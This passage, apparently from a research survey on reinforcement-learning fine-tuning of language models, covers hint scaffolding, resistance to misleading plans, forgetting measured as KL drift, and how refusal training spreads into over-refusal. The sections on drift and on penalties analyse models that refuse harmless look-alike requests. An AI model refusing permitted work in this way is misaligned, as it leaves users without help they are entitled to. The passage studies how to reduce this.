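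A model trained with hints may get better only at solving problems with hints. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts two hints for an equation containing x² − 5x + 6. One suggests factoring the left-hand side, which the model might have tried without help. The other gives the factors, (x − 2)(x − 3), which completes the crucial step for the model. Correct answers that depend on the second kind of hint are unlikely to help the model solve problems without hints.

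*Teach to Learn* (2026) found this problem in Qwen3-8B. When the model received several hints for each problem it had failed, its accuracy without hints rose quickly and then declined. With one hint per problem, accuracy rose more slowly but kept improving. The parameter changes that improved hinted answers were often nearly at right angles to those that improved unhinted answers, so improving one did little to improve the other.

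The paper's remedy is to reduce the weight of hinted attempts as the model starts to succeed without help. In simplified form, the weight is the share of problems on which every attempt fails, divided by the sum of that share and the share with mixed results. If every attempt fails on 60% of problems and results are mixed on 20%, the weight is 0.75. If those shares later swap, it falls to 0.25.

### Delaying hints: Scaf-GRPO

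Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, tested when hints should begin. Their method works as follows:

1. For the first 15% of training, the model gets no hints.
2. After that, if every attempt at a problem fails, the model receives a hint about the concept or formula it needs.
3. If it still fails, it receives an outline of a plan and then steps from a worked solution. Each kind of hint comes in four parts, added one at a time.
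4. As soon as an attempt succeeds, it replaces one of the failed attempts in the group, and training proceeds as usual.

The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven mathematics tests, all without hints.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 50.9% |
| No concept hints | 49.2% |
| No plan hints | 48.6% |
| Solution hints only | 48.4% |
| No solution hints | 48.0% |
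| All parts of a hint at once | 47.7% |
| Hints from the start | 46.2% |
| No hints at all | 45.2% |

Giving hints from the start lowered accuracy by 4.7 points (9.2% relative) compared with delaying them. The exact delay mattered less. Waiting for 5% of training gave 47.6% accuracy, and delays of 10% to 40% gave 49.5% to 50.9%. Zhang and colleagues explain that many early failures come from superficial problems, such as an unfamiliar answer format, which the model can fix by itself. They argue that giving hints at that stage makes the model dependent on them.

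The evidence that delaying hints helps a lot is limited. About four-fifths of the 4.7-point difference comes from two contests with 30 problems each, where the model trained with delayed hints solved eight more problems in total. These scores are also based on only one answer per problem. Averaging 16 answers per problem reduced the full method's lead over training without hints from 5.7 points to 3.3. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, did show the same pattern, scoring 41.5% with delayed hints, 38.7% with hints from the start and 37.6% with none.

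Giving hints early reduced their benefit but did not make either model worse on average than giving no hints. The result also does not support faded feedback, which is most frequent at the beginning. Scaf-GRPO starts with no help and later adds it only for problems the model cannot solve alone.

Other methods withdraw hints gradually. *LANG* (2026), which trains models to reason in several languages, starts by showing the model a full example of reasoning and smoothly shortens it to nothing. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes hints separately for each problem. After every set number of attempts at a problem, it removes the least valuable remaining hint, so the hints about the hardest steps last longest. With three hints and a removal after every ten attempts, the model would work without hints after 30 attempts.

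Their method raised one 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 55.5% to 62.6%. That before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from withdrawing the hints. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a hint only when all attempts at a problem earn the same reward, rather than following a fixed schedule.

### Limiting how often guidance appears: AutoScaffold

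*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of how often help should appear. Every ten training steps, a teacher model, GPT-5.5, reviews a smaller model's successes and failures and writes advice for each type of task. Before using new advice, the teacher compares it with the old advice and with no advice on separate tasks. The advice appears in at most half of the groups of attempts, and the teacher is instructed to start withdrawing it once the smaller model succeeds more than half the time without it.

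The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct completed simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away, when tested without advice.

| Advice during training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| In at most half of the groups | 93.9% |
| None | 86.7% |
| In every group | 86.0% |
| In at most half of the groups, untested | 79.8% |
| Fixed, taken from another project | 78.6% |

Constant advice removed the whole benefit, presumably because the model never practised without it. This resembles what the guidance hypothesis predicts, but the researchers varied the help in the prompt, not the frequency of feedback. The model received rewards for its attempts in every version. Constant advice also prevented the teacher from reducing support for tasks the model had mastered, so a lack of unaided practice may not explain the whole 7.9-point difference.

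The content of the advice mattered even more than its frequency. Models trained with untested or fixed advice scored well below the one trained with no advice. Updating the advice every 5 or 20 steps instead of every 10 lowered the score by less than four points.

The teacher varied its help during training rather than steadily reducing it. In one run it gave more advice during the first 50 steps and almost none by step 80, then increased it again for tasks that required moving two objects. On mathematics problems, the teacher controlled how much of each solution the model could see. The average share rose from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 steps and ended at 26.7%.

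To check whether these revisions helped, the researchers copied the household-task model at several points between steps 20 and 80. They trained each copy for 20 more steps with revised advice, the previous advice or none. Revised advice gave the best result every time, so withdrawing all advice at those points would have been premature.

Hints do not always improve on ordinary reinforcement learning. In a comparison that Zhang and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 68.5% on six mathematics tests after Scaf-GRPO and 68.7% after plain GRPO. AutoScaffold reached 70.1%.

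### Learning when to use guidance

A model may also receive guidance while it is being used, and some of it will be wrong. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models step-by-step plans, some useful and some misleading. They first tested three recent models on four kinds of task. Useful plans helped in eight of the twelve combinations of model and task, while misleading plans lowered scores in all twelve, by 2 to 43 points.

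The researchers then trained two smaller models to resist bad plans. They first used supervised fine-tuning, where each example paired a problem and a misleading plan with a successful response. They then used reinforcement learning, again with misleading plans, and rewarded the models only for completing the task. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, with each kind of plan compared with no plan. AIME 2026 is a mathematics contest, and WebShop is a simulated shopping site.

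| Training | AIME, good plan | AIME, bad plan | WebShop, good plan | WebShop, bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +13.3 | −20.0 | +10.4 | −9.8 |
| Supervised | −3.3 | −6.7 | +2.8 | −0.6 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | +6.7 | −16.7 | +2.8 | −1.2 |

Supervised training greatly reduced the harm from bad plans, but the models also made less use of good ones. This is overcorrection from a one-sided training set, since a model that ignores every plan fits the examples as well as one that ignores only the bad plans. Good plans added less partly because the models had become better at working without a plan, but scores with good plans also fell, from 80.0% to 70.0% on AIME and from 35.6% to 33.6% on WebShop.

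Reinforcement learning restored half of the original benefit of good plans on AIME, but it also brought back most of the harm from bad ones. It may therefore have partly undone the supervised training instead of teaching the model to distinguish good plans from bad. Wang and colleagues reject this interpretation, but AIME has only 30 problems, and reinforcement learning raised the score with good plans by three problems. On WebShop, it restored none of the lost benefit.

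The same models behaved differently when four copies worked together on AIME problems and could read one another's answers. Over 150 rounds, peer influence led the untrained model to change two wrong answers to right ones and two right answers to wrong ones. After supervised training there were eleven helpful changes and one harmful change, and after reinforcement learning there were five and three. Training to resist bad plans had not made the model ignore its peers. But these counts are small and cover all rounds, so they can't be used to calculate yielding or updating rates.

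### Drift, forgetting and the model's own outputs

Developers can also make training gentler by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested each on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no forgetting, whereas supervised fine-tuning to the same level made the model lose much more of its earlier ability.

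The best predictor of forgetting was drift, measured as the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task. The researchers averaged it over the original model's responses rather than the trained model's. Drift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language models. In a small image classifier, it explained 96%, far more than the size of the weight changes did.

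Two equally accurate models can drift from the original by different amounts. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 50% of the time, solves it by method B 10% of the time, and fails the other 40%. If training removes the failures and keeps the ratio of A to B, the new model uses A 83% of the time and B 17%. Its KL divergence from the original, averaged this time over the new model's responses, is log(1/0.6), or about 0.5. If the model instead learns from a teacher whose examples all use method B, it ends up using B every time, and the divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Reinforcement learning tends toward the first result because it selects among answers the model already gives.

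To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the classifier on the correct labels that required the least drift. This supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also found that a language model trained only on its own correct answers forgot about as little as one that also learned from its mistakes. Adding another model's wrong answers to supervised training did not give the same protection against forgetting.

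Other evidence mostly agrees, though the link between drift and forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting when models learned from answers produced through reinforcement learning, but the correlation between drift and forgetting was only 0.52, so drift accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In *GFT* (2026), supervised fine-tuning caused the most drift and the most forgetting in a small mathematics model, while GRPO largely preserved the model's earlier abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning barely reduced instruction-following in a family of reasoning models.

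Supervised training does not always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-14B and a Gemma model were trained on answers written by a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly than the Qwen student, which scored higher on a hard science test than the models trained by reinforcement learning. The match between teacher and student therefore matters, as did the learning rate in Piskorz and colleagues' experiment.

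These results apply less directly to refusals. Reinforcement learning can keep a model close to its original version only if the original already behaves well some of the time. Raising the refusal rate from 1% to 97% produces a divergence of about 4.3 with any algorithm. Gupta and colleagues found that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own safe responses didn't prevent over-refusal.

### Fewer steps, stronger penalties and tolerance

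Stopping training sooner limits drift. In *RL's Razor*, supervised models trained on science or tool use kept some of their earlier abilities when accuracy on the new task was moderate, but those abilities dropped sharply when accuracy was high. The last few points of improvement may cause the most loss. But this comparison is between models trained with different settings, not of one model over time, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

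Training for too long can also harm the skill being trained. In the Scaf-GRPO experiments, a model's average score fell from 55.1% to 54.0% when ordinary GRPO continued after the model had converged on the same data. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) notes that developers can use reward-model scores and a limit on KL divergence to decide when to stop.

Stopping refusal training early mainly trades one error for another. Less training reduces the unwanted spread of the trained behaviour but also weakens the behaviour itself, both in the three-weight model and in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments on bad advice.

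A stronger KL penalty has the same limitation. Under the ideal result of RLHF, training raises the log-odds of refusing the harmful request by the difference in reward divided by the strength of the penalty. The effect on the Python question is again 0.8 times as large, so a stronger penalty reduces both effects by the same proportion.

| Penalty strength | Refusal of the harmful request | Refusal of the Python question |
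|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 36% |

Doubling the penalty reduces over-refusal, but it also leaves the model complying with 40% of the harmful requests. Applying a penalty only outside the intended scope can work better, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiment. Reinforcement learning can also keep a model close to the original without an explicit penalty, as it did in *RL's Razor*.

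Another option is to correct only errors beyond some tolerance, as coaches do when they ignore small misses. GRPO already does a version of this, because a group in which every attempt succeeds produces no update. If a model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time, about 85% of its groups of eight attempts will contain only refusals and produce no update. However, GRPO gives a rare failure a large weight because it divides by the group's standard deviation. One failure among eight gets an advantage of about −2.6, while each success gets about +0.4.

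This tolerance covers only requests in the training set. By the time the three-weight model reliably refuses the harmful request, it also refuses the Python question most of the time, so it is too late to stop the corrections then. A developer would also have to monitor look-alikes such as the Python question and stop when the model began refusing them more often.

Yue, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Prompts Are Equal*, use a teacher to rewrite prompts that no longer produce a useful signal, including any the model already solves every time. For problems that combine text and images, they estimate how much the model could still learn from each prompt. The estimate is never negative and is zero only when all attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, so their default threshold of zero selects exactly those prompts for rewriting. This improved accuracy on one geometry test from 55.4%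 to 59.1%, but a developer trying to limit the pressure on a model might prefer to leave mastered prompts alone.

Developers could also avoid examples that contradict what a model is confident about. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that forcing a model to fit such examples can speed up forgetting. These examples are hard to avoid in targeted corrections, because developers often want to change answers that the model gives confidently.

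Mixing in examples of the old behaviour avoids some of these trade-offs. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model that can produce an old and a new kind of output. Supervised training on only new examples eventually removes the old kind entirely. If a fifth of the examples show the old kind, the model ends up producing it a fifth of the time. The simplified model does not respond to different requests, so the analysis cannot show whether a language model would use the old behaviour in the right places, which is what contrast examples teach.

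### The missing test of frequency

No published study appears to have varied the frequency of corrections while keeping their content and the total training fixed, and then measured behaviour outside the corrections' scope. The closest is *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which includes a method where an expert model grades fresh responses at regular intervals, such as every few hundred training steps, to update a reward model. The results were generally robust to reasonable changes in the interval. But the interval determines how often the reward model learns from the expert, and the language model still receives rewards between updates.

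The hint experiments do not fill this gap, because they measure success at mathematics, household tasks and other problems with checkable answers, not over-refusal or the yielding and updating rates. A hint also helps a model produce a good answer, whereas a correction determines which answers training makes more or less likely. A model that depended on hints would fail without them, which is a different fault from refusing a harmless request.

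A direct test could train two copies of a model on the same refusals and ordinary examples, with the refusals spread evenly through training for one copy and concentrated near the beginning for the other. The experimenter would have to keep the learning rate constant, because a decaying rate would also make the early corrections larger. The experimenter would then compare how often the copies refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, at points where both copies refuse harmful requests equally often.
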